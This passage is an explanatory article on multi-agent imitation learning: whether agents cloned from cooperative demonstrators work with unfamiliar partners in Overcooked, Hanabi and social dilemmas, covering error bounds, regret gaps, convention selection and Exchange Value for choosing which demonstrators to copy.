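# Does training on cooperative demonstrators transfer to unfamiliar human and AI partners?

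## Demonstrators, partners and what counts as transfer

An artificial agent can learn to cooperate from demonstrators, which are people or programs whose recorded behaviour is used to train it. The recordings come from particular partnerships with their own habits. The training transfers if the agent also cooperates with partners who do not appear in the recordings. This matters in practice because a finished agent will mostly work with unfamiliar people or with programs that other companies trained.

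Suppose a programmer trains an agent to play a simple video game in which two cooks make onion soup. The agent learns to imitate recordings of good pairs, who fetch a plate only when a soup is nearly ready. It then plays with a new partner who likes to lay plates out on every counter beforehand. The partner is competent and has the same goal, but none of the recordings show a kitchen full of plates, so the agent has no example to follow.

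The case is invented, but researchers have observed both parts of it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, copied human players of such a game and found that the copies sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other. As a crude remedy, they made a copy move at random after it had stood in one spot for three timesteps. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tried out agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online for anyone to play with. These agents had learned the game by trial and error, some of them with a copied human as training partner. When a person put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it back, although they were capable of every step towards the next soup.

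### Two meanings of cooperation

It would be odd to call those agents selfish, because both players in the soup game receive the same reward, so an agent that holds back its help lowers its own score. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides the field into work on common-payoff games, in which the whole team shares a single reward, and work on games in which each player has a separate reward and interests partly conflict. The second group includes social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does.

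In a social dilemma, being cooperative means being willing to give up some of one's own payoff to benefit others. The act itself may take no skill, like putting coins in a box. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so helping the others requires no such sacrifice, and good partners differ from bad ones in how well they fit their actions to what the other player is doing. Willingness and coordination skill don't necessarily go together. An agent trained to copy a generous donor may coordinate badly in a cooking game, and a high score in that game is no evidence of generosity. A finding that "cooperation transfers" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which of the two the experiment tested.

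Cooperating with a stranger is harder than competing with one, and Carroll and colleagues give a small example of why. In a competitive game, an agent plans for the worst and picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points. Its human opponent makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In a common-payoff game, the agent picks a branch worth 8 points because it assumes the human will make the matching move. The human makes a different move and both get 1, the worst possible result. An agent can therefore beat human opponents it has never seen and still be a bad teammate to the same people.

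### Two uses of a demonstration

The simplest thing to do with a recording is to copy it. Behaviour cloning treats the recording as a list of pairs, each consisting of a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that the demonstrator took in it, and trains a neural network to predict the action from the situation. The result, a clone, gives every possible action a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ recorded pairs:

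$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

A pair adds little to the sum if the clone gave the recorded action a high probability, and a lot if it gave a low one. It adds 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. The formula doesn't include the game's score or any situation that the demonstrators never reached. If they never filled the kitchen with plates, for example, even an excellent loss can't be used to predict how the clone would behave there.

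How much this hurts depends partly on the amount of data. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They gave their clones a hand-made description of the scene, 64 numbers such as the relative position of the nearest onion, hoping the clones would generalise from so little data. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues had more than 100,000 two-player games of the card game Hanabi for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). Their clones take in the whole history of a game, because a hint can still matter many turns later.

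The other use of a demonstration keeps the clone as a training partner. The programmer freezes the clone, puts it in the second player's seat and trains a new agent by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error towards a higher score. To the learner, the clone is one more part of the kitchen, which happens to move. Write $J(\pi, \pi')$ for the expected score when a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) plays with a policy $\pi'$. The learner then looks for a best response to the clone:

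$$\pi_{\text{BR}} = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_{\text{clone}})$$

Researchers call such an agent BR-BC or PPO-BC, where BC stands for behaviour cloning and PPO for proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Carroll and colleagues got the best results by first training the learner with copies of itself and then gradually replacing them with the clone.

The same recordings yield quite different agents in these two ways. A clone typically cannot outplay its demonstrators. A best response imitates nobody, and can play as no demonstrator ever did provided that it scores well with the clone. In one kitchen Carroll and colleagues' learner settled for letting its partner do most of the hard work. It also cannot learn to take advantage of the way people adapt, because the clone never adapts. A clone is in trouble when a stranger brings about situations missing from the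 recordings, and a best response when the stranger departs from the clone it learned against. (In Carroll and colleagues' simulations the best responses generally came out ahead.)

Recordings of human play can also supply the test partner. Carroll and colleagues split theirs in half and trained a clone on each half, one to train against and one to keep for the test. The second clone is a held-out partner, because it played no part in training. It is also a human proxy, a program trained on human play that stands in for people. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but Carroll and colleagues concede that two clones of the same pool of players very likely resemble each other more than either resembles a live person. Dizdarević and colleagues further improved their Hanabi clones by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from the human style. They keep the resulting proxies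 on a server, where other researchers can run a registered set of test games but cannot download the proxies to practise with.

### Practice partners and strangers

Much of this research compares its agents with ones that saw no demonstrations and learned by self-play, with copies of themselves as partners. Self-play searches for the pair of policies that scores best together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the weakness of this method with a game in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. Strangers can only guess, so they earn 0.1 points on average. An agent that practises with its own copy soon settles on one lever, such as the fourth, and earns the full point every time. Pulling the fourth lever is then a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that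 works only if both partners use it. A second run of the same program may settle on the seventh lever, and an agent from the first run paired with one from the second would earn nothing.

Hu and colleagues next cut the payoff of one lever to 0.9. Strangers who still try for the full point must guess among nine levers and can expect 0.11, while two strangers who both choose the 0.9 lever get 0.9. Self-play never settles on that lever, because partners who train together can coordinate on one that pays a full point. More self-play therefore does not help agents find the lever that works best with strangers.

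Cross-play exposes this by pairing agents that trained separately. The score for two agents A and B is $J(\pi_A, \pi_B)$, averaged over which agent takes which seat. The test is called inter-seed cross-play when both agents come from the same training method and differ only in random seed. Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents for each soup kitchen. In the smallest kitchen, the agents averaged 259 points with themselves and 257 with each other. In another, which rewards a less obvious division of labour, the averages were 163 and 59. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, say that a high inter-seed score is necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers, and that it is still the field's main measure.

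Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with an independently trained partner without having practiced together. In Hu and colleagues' strict definition, the partner's designers are also preparing for unfamiliar partners, and neither side may have recordings or any other record of how the other plays. The term has since broadened, and Chirra and colleagues include humans among the partners.

Ad hoc teamwork is an older and wider notion, in which an agent joins previously unknown teammates of any origin without prior agreement. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) compares it to a pick-up football match. The newcomer cannot assign positions in advance or change how the others play, but everyone wants the team to win, even if a striker has a private bonus for goals. The survey classes zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all rewards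 are identical. Its assumption of a common goal excludes free riders. Du and colleagues also include strangers whose aims may differ from the agent's own. The agent then has to reciprocate with well-disposed partners and resist exploitation by the others, and skill at a cooperative cooking task will not teach it to do this.

### The test games

In Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues simplified from a commercial video game, two players make and deliver soup. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. Carroll and colleagues' tests last 400 timesteps. The five standard layouts pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the players bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for a different job. In Coordination Ring, they have to get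 past each other on a loop. In Forced Coordination, neither player can finish a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, players do better if they pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it. Overcooked V2, the successor by Gessler and colleagues, restricts each player's view and varies the recipe at random, so a player may have to infer the order from what the other does.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) made Hanabi a standard test. In this card game for two to five players, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The team builds a stack in each of five colours, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank. Discarding recovers a token, but by Bard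 and colleagues' count a game allows at most 29 hints, too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team needs.

Players infer more than a hint literally says by asking themselves why their partner chose it. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured this effect in 425 games from a public website. The cards that people played failed about 26 percentage points less often than the visible cards and the literal content of the hints would predict. A stranger who uses different conventions understands the literal content of a hint but misses what else it was meant to convey.

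In Hanabi, each failed play loses the team a life, and the third ends the game. Under the published rules the team then scores zero, but much of the earlier research let it keep the points for the cards it had played successfully. Fukushima and colleagues call these rules strict and partial scoring. A team that loses its last life after successfully playing 18 cards scores 0 under strict scoring and 18 under partial scoring, so averages from two papers are comparable only if both use the same rule. The choice matters a great deal with unfamiliar partners, because misread hints lead to failed plays. Dizdarević and colleagues and Chirra and colleagues both use strict scoring.

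The best methods had come close to a perfect inter-seed score in Hanabi, so Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) proposed a different game, Yokai, in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*. Players sort face-down cards into colour groups using hints that can be ambiguous or false.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) offers more than 50 simulated worlds, in which players can have private interests, and over 250 test scenarios. Each scenario places a trained group, the focal population, in a familiar world with a background population it has never met. The trained agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. The main score is the average reward of the trained agents alone.

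One of these worlds, Clean Up, is a social dilemma for seven players. Players earn a point per apple, and apples grow only while somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In one scenario, four trained agents must keep the river clean while three newcomers only eat. In another, three trained agents join four hosts who do all the cleaning, and the visitors score best by eating without cleaning. An agent that faithfully copied a public-spirited demonstrator would earn fewer points there. A high Melting Pot score therefore means that the agents did well for themselves with the partners they met, whether or not they were generous.

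In the public goods game, the dilemma is how much to contribute to a common pot. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If all give everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player ends with 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pot grows from 60 to 96, so the three contributors end with 24 each and the free rider with 44. If only one player gives everything, that player ends with 8 and the others with 28 each. Each token contributed returns only 0.4 to its giver, whatever the others do, but produces a net gain of 0.6 for the group.

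Many plausible players of this game are conditional cooperators, who give only as long as their partners give. In a group where everyone contributes, their recorded behaviour looks the same as that of people who would give regardless, so a clone trained on that group could turn out to be either kind of player.

### A ladder of transfer

Partners vary widely in how much they differ from those an agent trained with. The list below runs roughly from most to least similar, though less similar partners are not always harder to work with. The Hanabi scores come from Chirra and colleagues and are for one plain self-play method, with every game in which the team lost all its lives scored as zero.

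1. Copies of itself. The method averages 24.53 out of 25.
2. Other runs of the same method. The average falls to 15.63, although nothing has changed except the random numbers.
3. Agents from other methods. With a community-built bot that follows a written set of human conventions, the self-play agents manage 3.96. The bot scores 21.05 with its own copy, so it is no weak player.
4. Human proxies. With bots trained on human games the average is 13.60, well above the rung before. How far the rungs predict one another is a matter for experiment.
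5. People. Unlike most proxies, they learn during the game. Some of Carroll and colleagues' human players noticed that an agent always took the same route to the serving counter and simply kept out of its way, which raises the agent's score without any merit on its part.
6. Weaker partners. Demonstrators are usually good at the game and the next partner may not be. One of Carroll and colleagues' planning programs, which worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, did far worse with a human proxy than with itself, largely, it seems, because the plan presupposed optimal movement and people move much more slowly.
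7. Uncooperative partners. The first six rungs can all share one reward. On this one the partner gains by letting the agent do the work, as the three newcomers in Clean Up do, and an agent whose demonstrators only ever dealt with contributors has seen no example of what to do about it.

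## What theory says about copying cooperative behaviour

A clone learns only from the situations that its demonstrators reached. It can end up in other situations by making a mistake, or because its partner does something that the demonstrators' partners never did. The mathematics of the first problem comes from single-agent tasks such as driving.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a clone plays with the same partner as its demonstrator did, for an episode of $T$ steps worth at most one point each. In the situations that the demonstrator meets, the clone picks a different action with probability $\epsilon$. One might expect it to lose about $\epsilon T$ points. But after its first error the clone may be somewhere that no recording covers, and nothing in its training discourages further errors there. In the worst case it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. At each of the $T$ steps,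 then, there is on average a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of a first error that costs up to $T$ points:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_{\text{clone}}) \le \min\{T,\ T^2\epsilon\}$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, and the minimum includes $T$ because the loss can't exceed that of losing the whole episode. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the quadratic bound and points to problems in which the loss does grow that fast. In one of them, a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last guess, so one error makes every later guess wrong until another error cancels it. With an error rate of 1% and 100 items, the paper's formula gives about 29 wrong guesses, compared with one if the errors were independent.

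In a 400-step game, the length of an Overcooked test, an error rate of one in a thousand allows a loss of up to 160 points out of 400. At one in a hundred, the quadratic term is 1,600, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The worst case requires that mistakes be hard to repair. Ross and colleagues also consider tasks in which the demonstrator, taking over after any single mistake, would end up at most $u$ points worse off. If the learner's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations its own play leads to, it loses at most $uT\epsilon$, which is 2 points in the 400-step game with $u = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$. Their algorithm DAgger is designed to keep this error rate low. The learner plays, the demonstrator says what to do in the situations the learner reached, and the learner is retrained on all the data collected so far. A partner who repairs the learner's mistakes should also help, by making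 $u$ smaller.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can beat the quadratic barrier without further assumptions, even if it can question the demonstrator. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that clones trained with the logarithmic loss, the one in the previous section's formula, can do better under certain conditions. For a given number of recordings, their guaranteed loss grows only in proportion to $T$ if the demonstrator never randomises and the clone uses one policy for all time steps rather than a separate one for each. For demonstrators who do randomise, the quadratic growth remains in general, though it disappears under a condition much like recoverability. People seldom do exactly the same thing twice, so human demonstrators probably count as randomising.

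### What a new partner changes

All these bounds assume that the world stays as it was during the recordings, and for a clone the partner is part of the world. If the partner follows policy $\nu$ and picks action $b$ with probability $\nu(b \mid s)$, the clone's action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ with probability

$$P_\nu(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

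A different partner means a different $\nu$, and therefore different situations. The error rate $\epsilon$ is an average over the situations that arose with the old partner, so it can be zero and still give no information about the new situations.

In the prisoner's dilemma, demonstrators with different strategies can leave identical records. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose two pairs of demonstrators each play ten rounds. In one pair, both players cooperate unconditionally. In the other, both play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. In both pairs, each player cooperates in all ten rounds and earns 30 points.

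Against a partner who always defects, an unconditional cooperator earns 0. A tit-for-tat player earns 0 in the first round, then defects along with the partner and earns 1 point in each of the remaining nine. But tit-for-tat is not always the better policy to copy. If the partner also plays tit-for-tat but defects once by accident in round four, an unconditional cooperator loses 3 points. A tit-for-tat player defects in the next round, the partner retaliates in the round after, and they alternate defections until the end.

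| Policy copied | With its fellow demonstrator | With a constant defector | With a tit-for-tat player who slips in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 24 |

More recordings of either pair would not help, because the partner never defects in them. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove the general result in *Matching Multiple Experts*. If two sets of policies produce the same situations and actions equally often, they act the same way in every situation they visit but may differ in any way elsewhere.

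### Two conventions

A clone can fail even when the demonstrations cover every possible situation. Suppose two players choose left or right at the same moment, ten times, and each earns a point whenever they match. Neither sees what the other chose, so the game has only one situation. If the demonstrators always go left, the recordings cover that situation completely, and a perfect clone also goes left every time. It earns 10 points with a demonstrator and 0 with a partner from a group that always goes right.

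Both groups are in a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, treat a convention as one of several equilibria, and call two conventions incompatible if a player from one and a player from the other do not form an equilibrium together. On this view, coordinating with strangers is a problem of equilibrium selection. Chirra and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination similarly, as a problem in which unseen partners must independently pick compatible strategies when several good equilibria exist.

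Players can still fail to coordinate even if they see each other's moves. A player who copies the partner's last move would fail to match someone who always goes right in at most one round, the first. But two players who both copy and start on opposite sides would swap sides every round and never match.

Competitive games have no such problem, at least for an agent that has found an equilibrium. As Lerer and Peysakhovich note, every equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, is the best policy against the worst possible opponent. The agent is therefore guaranteed at least its equilibrium score, even if the opponent departs from the equilibrium, so the opponent's mistake in Carroll and colleagues' competitive example could only help the agent. In their common-payoff example, the agent was not guaranteed the 8 points it counted on, because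 they depended on the human's move.

An agent could also secure a minimum expected score in the left-right game by tossing a coin each round. It can then expect 5 points with any partner, but it gives up half the points available with a partner from its own group.

### The value gap and the regret gap

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards for a copy of cooperative behaviour. The learner is a coordinator rather than a player, something like a navigation app that learns to recommend routes to drivers from an earlier app that did this well. The drivers are strategic, so they ignore a recommendation if they can do better for themselves.

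Call the expert coordinator's recommendations $\sigma_E$ and the learner's $\sigma$. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be player $i$'s expected score if everyone obeys, and $J_i(\sigma, \phi_i)$ the same player's score after switching to a deviation $\phi_i$ while the others go on obeying. The value gap is the most that any obedient player loses from the change of coordinator:

$$\max_i \big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

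A coordinator's regret is the most that any player could gain by disobeying, and the regret gap compares the learner's regret with the expert's:

$$R(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i} \big[J_i(\sigma, \phi_i) - J_i(\sigma)\big], \qquad \text{regret gap} = R(\sigma) - R(\sigma_E)$$

In a 10-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose the expert recommends tit-for-tat to both players, while the learner, having seen only cooperation, recommends unconditional cooperation. Players who obey get 30 points each under either recommendation, so the value gap is zero. Under the expert's advice, a player who disobeys can get at most 32 points, by defecting in the last round, so the expert's regret is 2. Under the learner's advice, a player who always defects gets 50 points, so the learner's regret is 20 and the regret gap is 18. With $T$ rounds, the regret gap is $2T - 2$, which grows without limit as the game gets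 longer.

Tang and colleagues split a deviator's gain into three parts to find where this comes from:

$$J_i(\sigma,\phi_i) - J_i(\sigma) = \big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i) - J_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i)\big] + \big[J_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i) - J_i(\sigma_E)\big] + \big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

For the constant defector, the left side is 20. The last bracket is the ordinary difference in value, here 0. The middle bracket is what the defector would have gained under the expert, $14 - 30 = -16$, which is negative because tit-for-tat players punish defection. The first bracket is $50 - 14 = 36$, and it depends entirely on what the expert would have recommended after a defection, which recordings of obedient players do not contain.

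The paper's own proof uses a game of $H$ steps in which the learner exactly matches the expert's recorded behaviour. One player's deviation leads to a state that the expert never visited, where the learner's advice differs from the expert's. A second deviation there opens a path that yields $H-2$ points. The expert's regret is 0 and the learner's is $H-2$. Both players share all rewards, so the deviations also raise the score of the player who follows the advice. The learner's advice is unstable, but neither player's score has suffered.

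Two algorithms keep the regret gap small, and each needs a way to find out what the expert would do off the usual path:

- MALICE assumes coverage: the expert visits every state with at least some fixed probability $\beta$. It gives extra weight to recorded states that would become common after a deviation.
- BLADES assumes an expert who answers questions. It tries out every possible deviation, asks the expert what to recommend in the states that follow, and retrains, much as DAgger does for one agent.

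Both also assume that any single deviation does at most a constant amount of damage, $u$. The regret gap is then at most of order $\epsilon u H$, where $\epsilon$ is the remaining imitation error under the worst deviation. Under the same coverage assumption, the bound for plain cloning is $1/\beta$ times as large, and $1/\beta$ can be very large. Before the last round of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma there are $4^9 = 262{,}144$ possible histories, so if a policy may depend on the whole history, the rarest one has a probability of at most one in 262,144. Demonstrators who reliably cooperate leave most of these histories unvisited. Questioning the expert is more realistic when the demonstrator is a program or a patient person, and impossible with an archive of old games.

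This theory partly applies to a single agent among strangers, if we treat the agent as following the copied policy and the stranger as the deviator. The argument about missing information still holds, because the agent has no record of how its demonstrator would have responded to the stranger. The size of the regret gap does not carry over, because regret measures the deviator's gain and leaves out the agent's own score. For example, the constant defector gains an extra 20 points while an unconditional cooperator loses 30, but in the game from the proof, the obedient player gains from the deviation.

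A small regret gap also doesn't guarantee coordination. In the left-right game, recommending left to both players has zero regret, since anyone who goes right alone earns nothing. BLADES, trained on experts from the left-hand group, would return this recommendation, and an agent that followed it would still earn nothing with a partner from the right-hand group. The regret gap addresses partners who could profit by exploiting the agent, so another kind of theory is needed for partners who merely act differently.

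### Learning an equilibrium from recordings

Since 2025, researchers have studied how many demonstrations it takes to recover an equilibrium rather than to match its score. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) concentrate on two-player zero-sum games, where a deviator's gain is the clone's loss. This is closer to the case of a cloned agent paired with a stranger, although the stranger here is an opponent.

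The bound for cloning depends on the ratio of how often each situation arises when one player switches to a best response to how often it arises in the recordings. If a best response leads to a situation that never appears in the recordings, the ratio is infinite. The paper also proves that this problem is unavoidable. For any method that learns from a fixed set of recordings, there is a game in which the copied policies stay exploitable by at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions change the situation. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight given to reward at the next step relative to the present one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this lower bound equals 100 steps' worth of reward. An agent that copies an equilibrium strategy in a competitive game may therefore lack the guaranteed minimum payoff it would have if it had worked the strategy out itself.

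Cloning works if each demonstrator's policy is the only best response to the other's. Otherwise, Freihaut and colleagues propose querying the expert, as BLADES does, but without its exponentially long search through all deviations. Their algorithm MAIL-BRO asks what the expert would do in situations the current copy would reach against a best-responding opponent. Instead of using a best response, MURMAIL trains an opponent to seek out situations where the copy and the expert disagree most. According to the proven bounds, halving the remaining gap takes about 4 times as many recordings for cloning, where cloning works, 16 times as many queries for MAIL-BRO, and 256 times as many for MURMAIL. In a small constructed game, cloning failed completely and MURMAIL succeeded when the ratio was infinite, but cloning could be more efficient when the ratio was finite.

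Bergerault and colleagues extended the analysis to games in general. If the demonstrators play an equilibrium that reaches every situation, a copy that matches their situations and actions exactly is also an equilibrium. They also found that an imperfect clone is safe without such coverage if each demonstrator's policy is dominant, meaning at least as good as any other whatever the other players do. With $n$ players and a cloning error $\epsilon_{\text{BC}}$, no player can then gain more than $2n\epsilon_{\text{BC}}/(1-\gamma)^2$ by deviating.

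This guarantee is of limited use for teaching cooperation, because it covers demonstrators who don't need to pay attention to their partners, and such demonstrators seldom cooperate in ways worth copying. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the dominant policy is to defect, and in the public goods game it is to contribute nothing. The left-right game has no dominant policy, because the best move depends on what the partner does.

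Generalisation is a more promising way round the coverage problem. The impossibility proofs assume that an unseen situation has nothing in common with any that the demonstrators visited. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner describe situations by features, and shows that the recordings need only cover those features. For example, a kitchen with plates on every counter may be new to the learner while the distance to the nearest onion is familiar. The features must still distinguish what matters. If they are the same for every situation, they are useless even though the recordings cover them perfectly. A learner that ignored whether its partner had just defected would wrongly apply what it had learned from cooperative partners. For cases where features don't suffice, the paper offers a method that queries the expert,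 and a version with neural networks clearly outperformed cloning at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

### Choosing a convention from a few observations

In the results so far, the learner has to get its whole policy from the recordings. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent can practise in a simulator, so it can learn by itself how to drive or hunt. It needs the recordings only to find out which convention the group follows, which takes much less information. For example, a single bit is enough to choose between driving on the left and on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group has already settled into some equilibrium.

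Their method, observationally augmented self-play, trains a full set of simulated players together. Each player $i$ maximises its own score plus a bonus for agreeing with the recorded actions $\mathcal{D}_i$ of the real player in the same role:

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in \mathcal{D}_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies and $\lambda$ for the weight of the bonus. The bonus is the cloning objective. It steers learning towards one equilibrium, and the agent learns how to behave everywhere else from the game's score. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes the effect as enlarging the convention's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which self-play reaches it.

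Lerer and Peysakhovich proved this for a simplified version in which two players take turns switching to a best response and the recordings affect only where they start. The proof covers games in which moving one player closer to a convention also moves the other's best response closer to it. In such games the data never shrink the basin, and at least one possible observation strictly enlarges it. A bonus that stays on throughout training is riskier because it can create new equilibria. Suppose five players each choose A or B and get a point for every other player who chose the same. If one is forced to choose A, a new equilibrium appears in which the other four choose B. Fading the weight $\lambda$ to zero during training can prevent this, though a fixed weight caused no visible problems in their experiments.

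There were three experiments, and the test partners in all of them were trained programs.

In a traffic game, ten drivers on a grid earned a point per destination and lost five per collision. Across 20 runs of plain self-play, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and drivers did badly when moved into a group with the other habit. The new method learned which side a group used from 20 observations, two per driver. A clone trained on the same observations could not drive well.

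In the second game, a speaker told a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols, which allows 6,840 incompatible languages. Cloning worked well enough for the speaker, whose whole policy is a table with three entries, but failed badly for the listener, who also has to move. The augmented method worked for both with relatively few observations.

The third was a stag hunt on an 8-by-8 grid. A plant gave 1 point to whoever stepped on it, and a stag gave 5 to each player if both stepped on it together and nothing to a lone hunter. Early in training a partner rarely joins the hunt, so agents trained by ordinary self-play learned to gather plants in every run. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to alter the rewards to train partners that hunted. Given a moderate number of observations of these hunters, new agents in the original game often learned to hunt, and they scored higher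 than pairs that had trained together without any data. The demonstrations led the learner to a better equilibrium that it would not have found alone, rather than just breaking a tie between equally good conventions.

This reasoning assumes that the group is in equilibrium, and even if it is, more than one strategy may fit the demonstrations. If the earlier prisoner's dilemma had no fixed end, and each round had at least a two-in-three chance of being followed by another, two tit-for-tat players would be in equilibrium but two unconditional cooperators would not. A learner could therefore rule out unconditional cooperation. It could not rule out players who cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever, because they are also in equilibrium and leave the same record as tit-for-tat players. Lerer and Peysakhovich considered only games in which nobody gains by abandoning cooperation,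 and left social dilemmas for future work.

The equilibrium assumption may be false for human partners. Carroll and colleagues rejected it for their cooking game because people play imperfectly and need not be in any equilibrium. Their best-response agents don't need the assumption, because they train with clones that copy people's mistakes too.

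## Copying only the demonstrators who contribute most

The theory so far assumes that the demonstrators are worth copying, but an archive of real games also contains clumsy and selfish players, and a clone trained on the whole archive imitates them too. Leaving them out would be easy if every player had an individual score, but often only the group has one. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Select to Perfect*, give the example of traffic recordings scored by the number of incidents, where the score covers all the vehicles even if only one driver was at fault. They estimate how much each demonstrator contributes to the group's score, then clone only those who contribute most.

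### From group scores to individual credit

A cruder remedy is to imitate everyone who played in a high-scoring game. This copies players who contributed little to the score and discards good players who had bad partners.

Game theory has a standard way to divide credit, the Shapley value. Imagine that $n$ players join a team one at a time, in random order, and that each gets credit for the change in the team's score on joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all $n!$ possible orders:

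$$SV_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o}\big[v(P_{i,o} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_{i,o})\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the score of a group $S$, and $P_{i,o}$ is the set of players who joined before player $i$ in order $o$.

Suppose there are three cooks. A and B score 10 together, A and C score 6, and B and C score 2. The formula also needs the score of each cook alone and of all three together, so suppose a lone cook scores 0 and the trio scores 12. Cook A then adds 0 when joining first, 10 when joining after B alone, 6 after C alone, and 10 when joining last. A's average over the six possible joining orders is 6. The averages for B and C are 4 and 2, and the three values add up to the trio's score of 12.

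But the kitchen has two places, so no recording can show a lone cook or a trio, and the 0 and the 12 were made up. The same difficulty arises in any game with a fixed number of players. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore replace joining with swapping. The Exchange Value of player $i$ is the expected change in a group's score when $i$ takes the place of a randomly chosen member:

$$EV_i = \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni i,\; j \in S}\big[v((S \setminus \{j\}) \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

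The average runs over all groups $S$ of the permitted size that do not include $i$, and over each member $j$ whom $i$ could replace. In the three-cook example, only the scores of the pairs are needed:

| Cook | Joins | Score changes | Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 2 to 6 (replacing B), 2 to 10 (replacing C) | +6 |
| B | A and C | 6 to 2 (replacing A), 6 to 10 (replacing C) | 0 |
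| C | A and B | 10 to 2 (replacing A), 10 to 6 (replacing B) | −6 |

When every group has been recorded, a quicker way to calculate a player's Exchange Value is to subtract the average score of the groups without that player from the average score of the groups with them. For A, this is 8 − 2 = 6. The Exchange Values of a population always add up to zero, so they compare players with each other and don't measure absolute skill. Cook B is average among these cooks and would have a negative value among better ones.

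Where the Shapley value does exist, replacing it with the Exchange Value doesn't change how the players rank. If groups of every size from 1 to $n-1$ were possible, the Exchange Value averaged over those sizes would equal $\frac{n}{n-1}\big(SV_i - \frac{v(N)}{n}\big)$, where $SV_i$ is player $i$'s Shapley value and $v(N)$ is the score of all the players together.

### Sparse and anonymous recordings

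Real archives rarely cover every possible group, since a hundred players can form more than 17 trillion groups of ten. Even in the kitchen example, the estimates go wrong if one pair is missing. Without the games A and B played together, the shortcut gives A a value of +4 and B a value of −4. It gives C no value, because C played in every remaining game and there are no games without C to compare them with.

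Franzmeyer and colleagues deal with this by clustering, which means treating several similar players as one so that their games can be pooled. To decide which players are similar, *Who to imitate*, the 2023 workshop version of the work, chooses the clusters that make the estimated Exchange Values vary as much as possible. Suppose two players have a true value of +6 and two have a true value of −6. If each cluster combines a good player with a bad one, both clusters average 0. Grouping the good players together and the bad players together gives clusters at +6 and −6, the widest possible spread. But luck also spreads out the estimates, so with few games per player this procedure could separate lucky players from unlucky ones.

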